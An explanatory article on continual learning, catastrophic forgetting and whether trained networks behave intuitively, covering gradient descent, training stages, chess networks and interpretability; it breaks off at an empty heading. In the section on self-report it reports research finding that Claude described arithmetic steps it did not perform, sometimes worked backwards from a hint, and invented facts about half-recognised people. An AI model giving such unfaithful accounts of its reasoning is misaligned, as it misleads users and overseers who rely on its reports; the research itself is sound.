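# Continual learning and the stability of learned behaviour in neural networks

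## How a network learns and what continual learning asks of it

Continual learning is learning from a changing stream of data or tasks, with the aim of gaining new abilities while keeping old ones. People do this all their lives, but it is hard to achieve in an artificial neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots and image recognition. Such a network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, and any further training changes those numbers. A company that trains its chatbot on legal documents may improve its legal answers but unintentionally make it worse at programming. Researchers therefore want to know how later training affects a network's existing behaviour, and which of its internal parts stay fixed while others change. Both questions relate to the older, more philosophical question of whether what a network acquires in training deserves a name like "intuition".

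### Weights, loss and one training step

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or codes that stand for pieces of text, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and outputs numbers. The weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. Each one sets how strongly one unit in the network influences another, and they are random at the start of training. A forward pass runs an input through the network once to produce an output, without changing the weights.

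A toy network with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the rest:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here ŷ is the output and y the correct answer. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared error, L = ½(ŷ − y)². Gradient descent reduces the loss by repeating one small step:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In the toy network, the rule for each weight is wᵢ ← wᵢ − η(ŷ − y)xᵢ, which subtracts the error times the input, scaled by η.

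Suppose both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the network has to learn example A, which has input (1, 0) and correct answer 1. The forward pass gives 0, so the loss is 0.5. The slope for the first weight is −1, so the first step raises that weight to 0.5. The next forward pass gives 0.5, and the loss drops to 0.125. More steps bring the first weight arbitrarily close to 1. The second weight stays at 0 because its input is 0.

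Large networks learn by the same rule, with billions of weights and the gradient averaged over a batch of examples. The rule uses only the error on the current examples, so it has no term for how a weight contributed to earlier ones.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide the training into three stages in *Beyond Static Models*, their survey of continual learning for language models. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

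Pretraining is the first and by far the largest. The model processes books, websites and papers, and gradient descent lowers the average surprise at each next token:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and xₜ is the token at position t. The true next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gave it a probability of 0.05. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions badly.

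Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses, and train the model with the same kind of loss to make those responses probable. Fine-tuning in general means any further training of a model on narrower data or tasks.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and receives a score for each, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Examples generated by the model being trained are called on-policy data. When the scores stand in for human judgement, they usually come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. The best-known method is proximal policy optimization. In the formula given by Chen and colleagues, it takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and clips that ratio to a narrow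 band around 1. With a band of 0.2, the method stops rewarding increases in a good answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, which discourages large changes. Direct preference optimization, also in their survey, drops the separate reward model and trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

Scores no longer come only from human preference. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks.

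After training, developers usually freeze the weights and release the model. A user's praise or correction in a chat then doesn't change the weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Freezing prevents hostile users from training the model to be abusive, and well-meaning ones from gradually eroding what it has learned. It also keeps safety tests valid. *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion column in Mint, points out that if a model's weights keep changing after release, a test before release describes the model only as it was on the day of the test.

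### Three ways a released system can change its behaviour

A chatbot's behaviour can change from one day to the next even when its weights are frozen. Much confusion about whether AI systems "learn" comes from failing to distinguish the ways this happens.

The quickest way to change a model's behaviour is to put new text in its context window. The context window is the text that a model processes at one time, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. In-context learning is a change in the model's behaviour that this text causes while the weights stay the same. Patel (2025) described an example in a June essay on his Dwarkesh Podcast site. When he drafts an essay with a model paragraph by paragraph, its suggestions are poor at first. After he rewrites a paragraph himself and pastes it in, they improve. The improvement is lost when the session ends, because a new session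 uses the same weights but its context doesn't contain his corrections.

Stored notes last longer. The system keeps text in a database outside the model, and software copies pieces that seem relevant into the context. Chatbots normally remember a user's name from last month this way. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic introduce „visarea”, un sistem care permite agenților AI să învețe* describes a more elaborate version that Anthropic calls "dreaming", in which a scheduled process reviews an AI agent's past sessions, picks out repeated mistakes and shared preferences, and writes notes for later sessions. The law firm Harvey reported a sixfold rise in its rate of completed tasks, but this is a customer's figure from a product announcement and isn't backed by a controlled test. People can read and correct such notes, but whatever the writer leaves out is lost to later sessions. Patel complains that after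 the coding tool Claude Code compressed a session into a summary, it would often undo an optimization he had worked hard for, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Training new weights is the remaining option, and the only one that alters the network itself. A developer fine-tunes the model, and the new behaviour then appears without any reminder in the context. Low-rank adaptation, a popular technique, does this without changing the original weights, by training a small set of additional ones. A model can also write its own training data, as in 2025 work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in Mint's column. By the column's account, a model with one billion weights went from solving none of a set of test puzzles to solving over 70 per cent after updating its weights on notes it had written. A change of weights is harder to inspect than a note in a database, and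 it can disturb behaviour unrelated to the new material.

That disturbance is what continual learning has to control.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Chen and colleagues state the problem formally. There is a sequence of tasks, numbered 1 to T. Each task t comes with its own training set Dₜ, and the inputs of different tasks follow different distributions. A single network f, with weights w, has to make the total loss over all of them small:

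minimize over w: Σₜ E[L(f(x), y)], with the examples (x, y) of each term drawn from Dₜ

In continual learning, tasks arrive one after another. While the network trains on task 5, its developers may have deleted the data for tasks 1 to 4, or may lack the right to keep them, so gradient descent uses only the loss on task 5 instead of the total loss across all five tasks. The survey's criteria for success include maintaining performance on old tasks, forward transfer (earlier learning helps with a new task) and backward transfer (learning a new task improves performance on an old one).

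Continual learning requires both stability and plasticity, which conflict with each other. Stability is the degree to which learned behaviour survives later weight updates, and plasticity is the network's ability to learn something new from further training. A network with frozen weights, for example, has perfect stability and no plasticity. A failure of stability is called catastrophic forgetting, a large and fast loss of performance on earlier tasks, while loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn new ones.

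The name for this conflict, the stability-plasticity dilemma, comes from Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician and theorist of the brain. Grossberg (1984) made it the central design problem of *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asking how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". One of his biological examples is an adult's ability to reach for an object in view. This ability seems fixed for life, yet it adapts rapidly when an experimenter puts inverting prisms over the person's eyes. The capacity for fast change must have been there all along, so a theory has to explain what kept it from responding to every meaningless fluctuation in the years before.

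Grossberg argued that no single cell can distinguish relevant signals from irrelevant ones, because relevance shows only in whether the whole system succeeds or fails. His answer was adaptive resonance theory, which he dates to 1976 in a later memoir, *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. In outline, a network of this type compares each input with its stored categories. It adjusts a category only when the match is good enough, and assigns a sufficiently novel input to an unused category.

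Gradient descent has no such check, and the toy network shows the consequence. The network has learned example A, and its weights are (1, 0). Example B has input (1, 1) and correct answer 0. The forward pass gives 1, so the error is 1, and one step at a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to (0.5, −0.5). The output for B is now exactly right, but the output for A, which was right before, has fallen to 0.5. The step changed the first weight simply because its input was active in B.

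Yet the two examples do not conflict, because the weights (1, −1) give the correct output for both. The network can reach these weights if training keeps presenting both examples. If training alternates between A and B, one step each, the output for A after each step on B is 0.5, 0.63, 0.72, then 0.79, and it reaches 0.97 after ten rounds. The output for B is exactly right after each of these steps. Ordinary training does this on a huge scale. Developers shuffle the whole data set and draw each batch at random, so the average step follows the gradient of the total loss. If a step makes the output for an old example worse, that shows up as an error the next time a similar example is drawn.

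Shuffling avoids the dilemma by keeping the mix of data the same throughout training. This works only while all the data are available, which is no longer the case for a language model once pretraining ends and fine-tuning begins. Chen and colleagues review many methods for continual pretraining, which train the existing weights on new text, often mixed with some of the old, and cost much less than starting over. Transformer's claim that developers who want to update a model must retrain it on everything it already learned plus the new material is therefore too strong. Chen and colleagues name forgetting as the main risk of continual pretraining.

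### Circuits

Researchers can tell from scores on old and new tasks that a network's behaviour has changed, but not where in the network the change occurred. To locate it, they study circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and connections that each carry out an identifiable computation.

Many language models contain a circuit that continues repeated phrases. Suppose a story mentions Anna Kovacs once, and the name Anna appears again a page later. A component in an early layer has attached to each word a trace of the word before it, so "Kovacs" carries the trace "Anna". A component in a later layer matches the current word, "Anna", to that trace and raises the probability that "Kovacs" comes next. The two components and the connection between them make up the circuit. A researcher can test this explanation by switching off one of the components, which should stop the copying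 but leave most unrelated behaviour intact. Once researchers have identified a circuit, they can investigate whether later training changed the computation itself or only when the network uses it.

### Why the subject became prominent

Continual learning was a specialist's concern for decades. It became a public argument in 2025, once language models were good enough for people to try to employ them like staff. In a June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He argued that a human video editor is valuable after six months because of the many small things they have noticed on the job, whereas a model stays as good as it was on the first day. He gave even odds that an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does by 2032. In a later passage, quoted by a commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he expects laboratories to announce something they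 call continual learning fairly soon, with the human-level version taking another five to ten years. Amodei is much more hopeful. When Patel raised the video editor example with him in February 2026, he guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds. He also doubted that continual learning is strictly necessary, because broad training together with a long context might be mostly enough, and coding agents already pick up an unfamiliar codebase by processing it in context. Patel replied that code is a special case, since a codebase is a written memory of the job and most jobs have none. That exchange opened a dispute over how far context can substitute for updating the weights. Amodei added that Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway, with a "good chance" of success within a year or two, which means by early 2028.

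## Whether trained networks behave intuitively

A strong chess player often sees a good move at a glance and cannot explain how they found it. A trained network also produces its output at once, in a single forward pass, through steps that no programmer wrote. Whether this similarity makes the network's behaviour intuitive depends partly on what "intuition" means, which psychologists and philosophers have disputed for decades. It also depends on what happens inside the forward pass, which researchers have only recently begun to observe.

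### Four accounts of intuition

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation calls up something in the expert's memory that contains the answer. Much of his evidence came from chess. In a 1973 study, William Chase and Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed most of the pieces correctly, and a beginner only a few. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did about as badly as the beginner, so his advantage lay in knowing the patterns of real games. Simon thought that such patterns were built up through years of conscious work, and he called intuition and good judgement "analyses frozen into habit".

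The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had catalogued the errors of quick judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they adopted Simon's definition and asked when to trust an intuition. They settled on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but picking stocks fails the first, however long someone has done it. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people feel it whether or not the conditions hold.

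The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that experts rely on stored rules at all. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how learners move from following explicit rules to responding directly to whole situations. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver does it without consulting a rule. The brothers reported a test in which the international master Julio Kaplan had to add up numbers, read out at about one per second, while playing chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. One player is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that fast chess needs hardly any conscious calculation.

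In his 1988 paper *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky divides the mind into a conscious rule interpreter, which follows verbal instructions step by step, and an "intuitive processor", which handles perception, fluent speech and practised skill. The intuitive processor is a network of simple units. Smolensky's central claim is that a complete and precise description of its work must be in terms of the units and their connections, rather than the concepts people use for the task, such as "fork" or "exposed king" in chess.

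On all four accounts, an intuition is fast and comes from practice, and the person who has it cannot explain the steps. Instinct is also fast and hard to explain, but it comes from evolution. A newborn, for example, grasps a finger without having learned to. The nearest counterpart in a network is whatever its designers build in before training. Habit does come from practice, but it ties one response to one cue and persists when circumstances change, as when someone keeps reaching for a light switch that an electrician moved last month. An intuition should change when a relevant detail changes. A memorised answer, such as an entry in the times table, covers only the items a person has learned. Deliberation goes through steps in order and takes longer on harder problems, and the thinker can usually describe the steps.

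### The argument for network intuition

The case for calling networks intuitive has three premises:

1. Intuition is a fast response, formed by practice, whose steps the agent cannot report.
2. A forward pass of a trained network yields responses of this kind.
3. Intuition requires nothing more.

It follows that trained networks have intuition.

The definition in the first premise relies on a popular picture of the mind, in which a fast, automatic System 1 produces intuitions and a slow, effortful System 2 checks them. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in a 2018 paper that this picture is a myth, because the features it groups together can occur separately. For example, an experienced driver brakes quickly and with little effort, but she also does it on purpose and can stop herself. If no system has all the System 1 features, a network's speed is no evidence that it resembles human intuition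 in any other respect.

Riddles known as stumpers give these critics some support. In one, Alex is a blood relative of Bobbie, and Bobbie of Charlie, yet Alex and Charlie are unrelated. (They could be Bobbie's parents.) Most people have neither a tempting wrong answer to this riddle nor a procedure for solving it, so Goldstein, Havin and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Stumpers*, place such riddles outside both systems. They gave 76 of them to people and to four models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 generations. People solved 38 per cent, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 58 per cent. But when the task was to pick the right solution out of two, the models averaged only 41 per cent, which is below chance. People who had solved their riddle always picked correctly, and those who had failed still did so 64 per cent of the time. People therefore found checking an answer easier than solving the riddle,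 while these models found it harder. The models' solving scores may be inflated, since the riddles came from a compendium published in 2021 and may have been in the training data. On reworded versions, which had not been tested on people, the average of the two stronger models fell to 43 per cent.

The argument does not depend on the two systems. It requires only that some responses are fast, practised and impossible to report, whatever produces them, and nobody doubts that such responses exist. Without the two systems, however, any further claim needs testing, including the claims that networks share human biases and that they are good at the same things as human intuition.

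### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) ran such a test in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, using puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a standard tool in research on human reasoning. In one puzzle, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, the potato costs $1 more than the camera, and the task is to find the price of the camera. The correct answer is 20 cents, which makes the potato $1.20. The tempting answer is 40 cents, but then the potato would cost $1.40 and the pair $1.80.

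Tempting errors are good evidence of how someone reached an answer. A correct answer could come from quick judgement or careful working, but someone who answers 40 cents has probably relied on quick judgement.

The researchers used 150 puzzles. Some were about prices, like the one above. Others were about rates: if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours, how long do 4 people need for 4 jackets? The rest were about doubling: a bat colony doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, so when was the cave half full? The researchers also recruited 500 people online, gave each a few randomly chosen puzzles, and excluded the 45 who admitted to using a language model or some other aid. The table shows the results for the later models, from a revised version of the paper that includes GPT-4. The remaining answers were wrong in some other way.

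| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| The same model, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 0% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% |

Small early models mostly gave wrong answers that were not intuitive, such as GPT-1's "a lot". Only models good enough to follow the question gave the intuitive but wrong answers, and the best version of GPT-3 gave them more often than people did. With ChatGPT, these answers suddenly became rare.

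Part of the reason is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually wrote out their working first. Each forward pass yields one token, and the next pass takes in everything written so far, so the text serves as a notepad. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to deliberation. To test the models without the notepad, they asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation. GPT-4 still solved 88 per cent of the puzzles, using only the few passes needed to write an answer such as "$0.20". Some psychologists think that people can also make correct snap judgements about these puzzles, so the high score doesn't rule out that GPT-4 answered intuitively. If anything, GPT-4 without its notepad seems to have well-trained intuition, unlike GPT-3, whose intuition seems badly trained.

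In a companion paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested whether GPT-3 was simply bad at arithmetic by removing the misleading wording from the puzzles. When they deleted the "more than" phrase from the price puzzles, GPT-3 answered all of them correctly. It answered 98 per cent of the doubling puzzles correctly when they no longer mentioned doubling. The altered puzzles are also easier, but the results show that the original wording triggered the errors and that GPT-3 could do the sums.

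A bigger worry is contamination, where the test was already in the model's training data. The original test has only three questions, all of them famous, so Hagendorff and colleagues used new puzzles with different objects and numbers. This rules out the recall of stored answers, but the price puzzles can still be solved by a fixed formula, which is to subtract the difference from the total and halve the result. The researchers concede that ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar puzzles for it to answer such questions immediately. They also showed that even two solved examples in GPT-3's context, with no change to its weights, raised its accuracy on the rate puzzles from 2 to 92 per cent. However, copying the duration in the question always gives the right answer to those puzzles, so the model may have learned that shortcut. On the price puzzles, it took 30 examples to raise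 accuracy from 0 to about 78 per cent.

On Simon's account, exposure to similar puzzles does not count against calling a model's behaviour intuitive, since practice consists of such exposure. It would count if the model could solve only puzzles that fit a familiar template. Evidence on this comes from fifty questions that each contain a false assumption but share no template, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-3 accepted the false assumption in 72 per cent of these questions and people did so in 64 per cent, while GPT-4 answered 88 per cent correctly. The researchers counted a model's answer as a mistake of this kind only if the model could state the relevant fact when asked separately. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that GPT-3 accepted the assumptions because people rarely answer a question by challenging it, so its training text contained few examples of that. This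 fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions rather well. Pretraining gives prompt and plentiful feedback, but the feedback concerns which words come next. A model can therefore learn to predict reliably how a conversation usually goes without learning to judge reliably what is true.

These results come from older models such as GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Current reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer, so their scores on such puzzles reflect the whole chain of forward passes and are little guide to any single pass. Only tests with the working switched off bear on intuition. The 200 questions have also been public for years, and newer models may have trained on them, so a perfect score today would be much weaker evidence than GPT-4's 88 per cent was.

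### Strong chess without search

Chess is a harder case because people and traditional programs both play it by looking ahead. A chess engine searches through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, then compares the resulting positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play without searching.

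"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained networks on ten million games from Lichess, a free chess site. The engine Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. To play, the software runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

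In fast games against people, the network reached a Lichess rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues consider grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6 per cent for DeepMind's chess engine AlphaZero using 400 steps of search per move. Memorised answers cannot explain the network's puzzle score, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had occurred in training.

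The network had some help. When its five best moves all seemed certain to win, it tended to drift between ways of winning, so the researchers let Stockfish confirm the position and choose among the five. They also added a check to stop the network from repeating a position three times, which would allow a draw. Its rating against other programs was only 2299. Unlike people, these programs don't resign in lost positions, and they may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

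The play doesn't look like habit either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, describes a similar network that advances a pawn to trap a white rook on b3 when there is a white pawn on b2. If the b2 pawn is removed, the network no longer does this. A habit of pushing pawns at rooks would not depend on the b2 pawn. The same network also found the grandmaster Nigel Short's famous long king march.

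"Analyses frozen into habit" accurately describes the network of Ruoss and colleagues, even though it never played a game during training and so arguably never practised. Its skill is a compressed copy of Stockfish's searches. A person who studies annotated games also gets much of their judgement from someone else's analysis. Leela's training is closer to human practice, since it learns from games its own networks play, in which a search picks each move.

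### Look-ahead inside the network

A network can play chess without a separate search program and still do something like searching internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in the part of Leela that proposes moves. This part has 15 layers, each with a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it has computed about a particular square.

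In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network only recognises a typical knight sacrifice, its activations for h4 should hardly matter to its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching, running the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which a different move is best. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how far the probability the network gave the correct move fell.

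Across 22,500 puzzles, the network's choice of first move depended heavily on the square where the player's second move would land, h4 in this example. Patching that square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. Patching the most influential unrelated square lowered them by an average of only 0.55, which would take it to 37. The researchers also found an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, that often carries information from the square of the later move back to that of the first. Removing that link, one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers identified the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per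 cent for the same classifier on an untrained network.

A search compares several lines of moves rather than following just one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network also makes such comparisons. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also traced the look-ahead as far as the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh, counting both sides' moves. The amount of look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. Jenner and colleagues had chosen puzzles that a weaker version of Leela fails, so the network's moves in quiet positions may come mostly from recognition.

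Look-ahead also occurs in language models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, had candidates for the final word of a line before it began writing the line. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated an internal pattern for Texas and then arrived at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

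These findings are a problem for any definition of intuition as the absence of intermediate steps. They are also a problem for Simon's account, since working out that a rook can go to h4 after a pawn has left the h-file takes more than recognising a pattern. The definition in the first premise is less affected because it only requires that the agent cannot report the steps. Such inner look-ahead also differs from deliberation in an important way, because the network has a fixed number of layers and so cannot spend longer on a harder position.

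Smolensky's claim comes out half right. Researchers can describe part of what the network does in ordinary chess terms, such as "the rook goes to h4 next", and predict what happens when they interfere with it. But Jenner and colleagues stress that they have no precise account of how the look-ahead works. (Whether circuits like these survive further training is another matter.)

Leela doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) determined which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. They call these "forgotten puzzles", although the forgetting happens within one forward pass and is unrelated to later training. Most of the correct moves were sacrifices, and in 68 per cent of cases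 the network chose a quiet move instead. The look-ahead was working as usual. Leela's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97 per cent of these puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play in the last layers, so they shifted the network's internal numbers at a late layer to place less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000, the altered network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The exact mechanism remains uncertain because they tested only one network and measured safety with an older engine's formulas. Still, Leela in these positions resembles a person who has spotted the sacrifice and plays the safe move anyway. Caution works in most games but fails in the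 rare positions where a sacrifice wins, roughly as one would expect of an intuition formed with little practice in such positions.

Sandmann and colleagues draw a parallel to reasoning models. Such a model guides a search through possible chains of written reasoning, and reinforcement learning then trains it on the chains that succeeded. If Sandmann and colleagues are right, the model gradually learns to answer quickly what it once had to reason through slowly, much as Simon believed people do.

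### A model's account of its own arithmetic

Leela meets the requirement that the agent cannot report its steps, but only trivially, because it outputs moves and cannot report anything. A thermostat meets the requirement in the same way. A language model does give accounts of how it reached an answer, and researchers can compare these accounts with the model's internal computation.

Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 with how it says it does. The model uses two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit exactly. Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second gives 5 as the last digit, because 6 + 9 is 15, so the answer must be 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that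 the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do them internally without such guidance.

This is the best evidence that networks meaningfully meet the reporting requirement. A critic could object that people lack access to their intuitions, whereas the model does not introspect at all and only produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question. But human reports may be no better. In a well-known experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, yet gave reasons such as the knit, and almost all denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded in 1977 that people often explain their choices from general ideas about what causes choices, without observing the real cause. Anthropic's explanation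 for Claude is very similar. However, most adults add 36 and 59 step by step and can report the steps correctly, so the task is deliberation for them but closer to intuition for the model.

Claude's accounts are sometimes right. When it wrote out its working for the square root of 0.64, the researchers found that it had computed the square root of 64 internally, as it wrote. For the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. Written reasoning can therefore be either deliberation or a rationalisation produced afterwards, which is another reason for caution about what reasoning models write. However, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so failing to find a trace of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one.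 Models may also have more to report than the arithmetic case suggests. Anthropic lists internal states that a model could in principle describe, including whether it knows of a person and whether a statement is true.

Claude's answers about people also show, on a small scale, how recognition in Simon's sense can go wrong. By default, Claude declines to answer questions about people, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" pattern that suppresses the refusal. When Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the pattern can still suppress the refusal, and Claude makes something up. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence applies here too, since familiarity doesn't guarantee knowledge.

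Networks don't have to add in this patchwork way. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add whole numbers, and verified the complete algorithm it had learned, including how it handles rare cases. Smolensky thought it was impossible to give such a full account of an intuitive processor in everyday terms, so by his standard their network isn't intuitive, though it may be as fast as Claude. The second premise therefore holds for many trained networks on many tasks, but not all, and one has to look inside the networks to find out which.

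### Whether intuition needs a body or a feeling

Philosophers attack the third premise most. Dreyfus held that skill belongs to creatures with bodies and needs. In a 1988 essay about networks, he and his brother argued that any set of examples allows many generalisations, and that a network will arrive at the ones people find natural only if it shares their sense of what is similar and what matters. They thought this would take something like a human body, with human desires and emotions.

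Language models provide mixed evidence for this view. GPT-3 had no body, yet it generalised from text in a way similar enough to people's that it made the same kinds of mistakes. Much of the human sense of similarity therefore seems learnable from what people write. On the other hand, Hagendorff and Fabi suspect that wording tricked GPT-3 so easily because it had only language to go on, whereas people can also draw on experience of the world. Chess provides little evidence either way, because bodies matter less in chess than in almost any other skill. A fairer test would use skills Dreyfus cared about, such as driving or nursing, with the system acting in the world. For now, his objection is strongest as a doubt about how far network intuition extends.

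The requirement of felt experience is harder to test. Many philosophers use "intuition" for a conscious state. George Bealer, for example, argued that to have an intuition is for something to seem true to you. On that definition, puzzle scores and activation patching could not show that a network has intuitions, because neither reveals whether anything seems true to it. Hagendorff and Fabi go further and write that intuitions "obviously never occur as a mechanism" inside the models, but their experiments cannot support such a strong denial because they tested only behaviour.

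A defender of the argument can answer that Simon's definition doesn't include feeling, and that psychologists have studied expert intuition for decades by looking at speed, accuracy and practice. This is a fair reply as long as the conclusion is also limited to behaviour. Trained networks often behave intuitively. They respond quickly to new cases, on the basis of practice, by steps that their outputs don't describe correctly. Whether they have intuitions in Bealer's sense is a question about consciousness, which the experiments on chess, puzzles and sums don't help answer.

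## Forgetting and how learning one task damages another

Later training can erase what a neural network has learned. When the loss is large and fast, it is called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. The second name comes from Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who described the effect in 1989 after teaching a small network to add.

### The first experiments

McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts, such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2, and kept testing it on the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five training trials on the twos, to 1 per cent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth trial. The new training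 at first disrupted even 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belonged to both sets.

Some forgetting was expected, since people also lose old associations when they learn competing ones. In a 1959 study, Barnes and Underwood taught people pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then new adjectives for the same syllables. Memory for the first adjectives faded fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a version of this task, with an extra input that marked which list applied. It lost the first list abruptly, and tended to produce something close to the new adjective when the old one was correct. Adding units to the middle layer, changing the learning rate and training more on the first list each failed to prevent this. But the network learned both lists without trouble when it was trained on them together.

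Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same weakness in a different kind of test, recognition, where people study a list of items and later say which ones they have seen before. Ratcliff modelled this with encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input, so a good reproduction can serve as a sign of familiarity. The networks studied the items in sequence and rapidly lost well-learned ones as new ones arrived. As learning went on, they also got worse at telling studied items from new ones, or improved and then got worse, whereas people get better at this with more study. Items learned in groups survived better than items learned singly, but the losses were still large.

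These experiments used small networks and a strict test. French explains that the test counted an answer as lost unless every output unit was within 0.5 of its original target, so a score of zero doesn't show that training had erased everything. Such networks could often relearn the lost items quickly. The networks also started from random weights. When McRae and Hetherington later trained networks on a random sample of a highly regular domain before the test sequence began, the catastrophic interference disappeared.

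Catastrophic interference sometimes seems to occur in people and other animals too. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning new arm movements show it under some conditions and seem immune to it under others. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They adapted no faster to the last change than to the one before it, as if the 8-second training had erased the original learning. Rats that had first learned both delays together could switch between them rapidly.

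### How to measure forgetting

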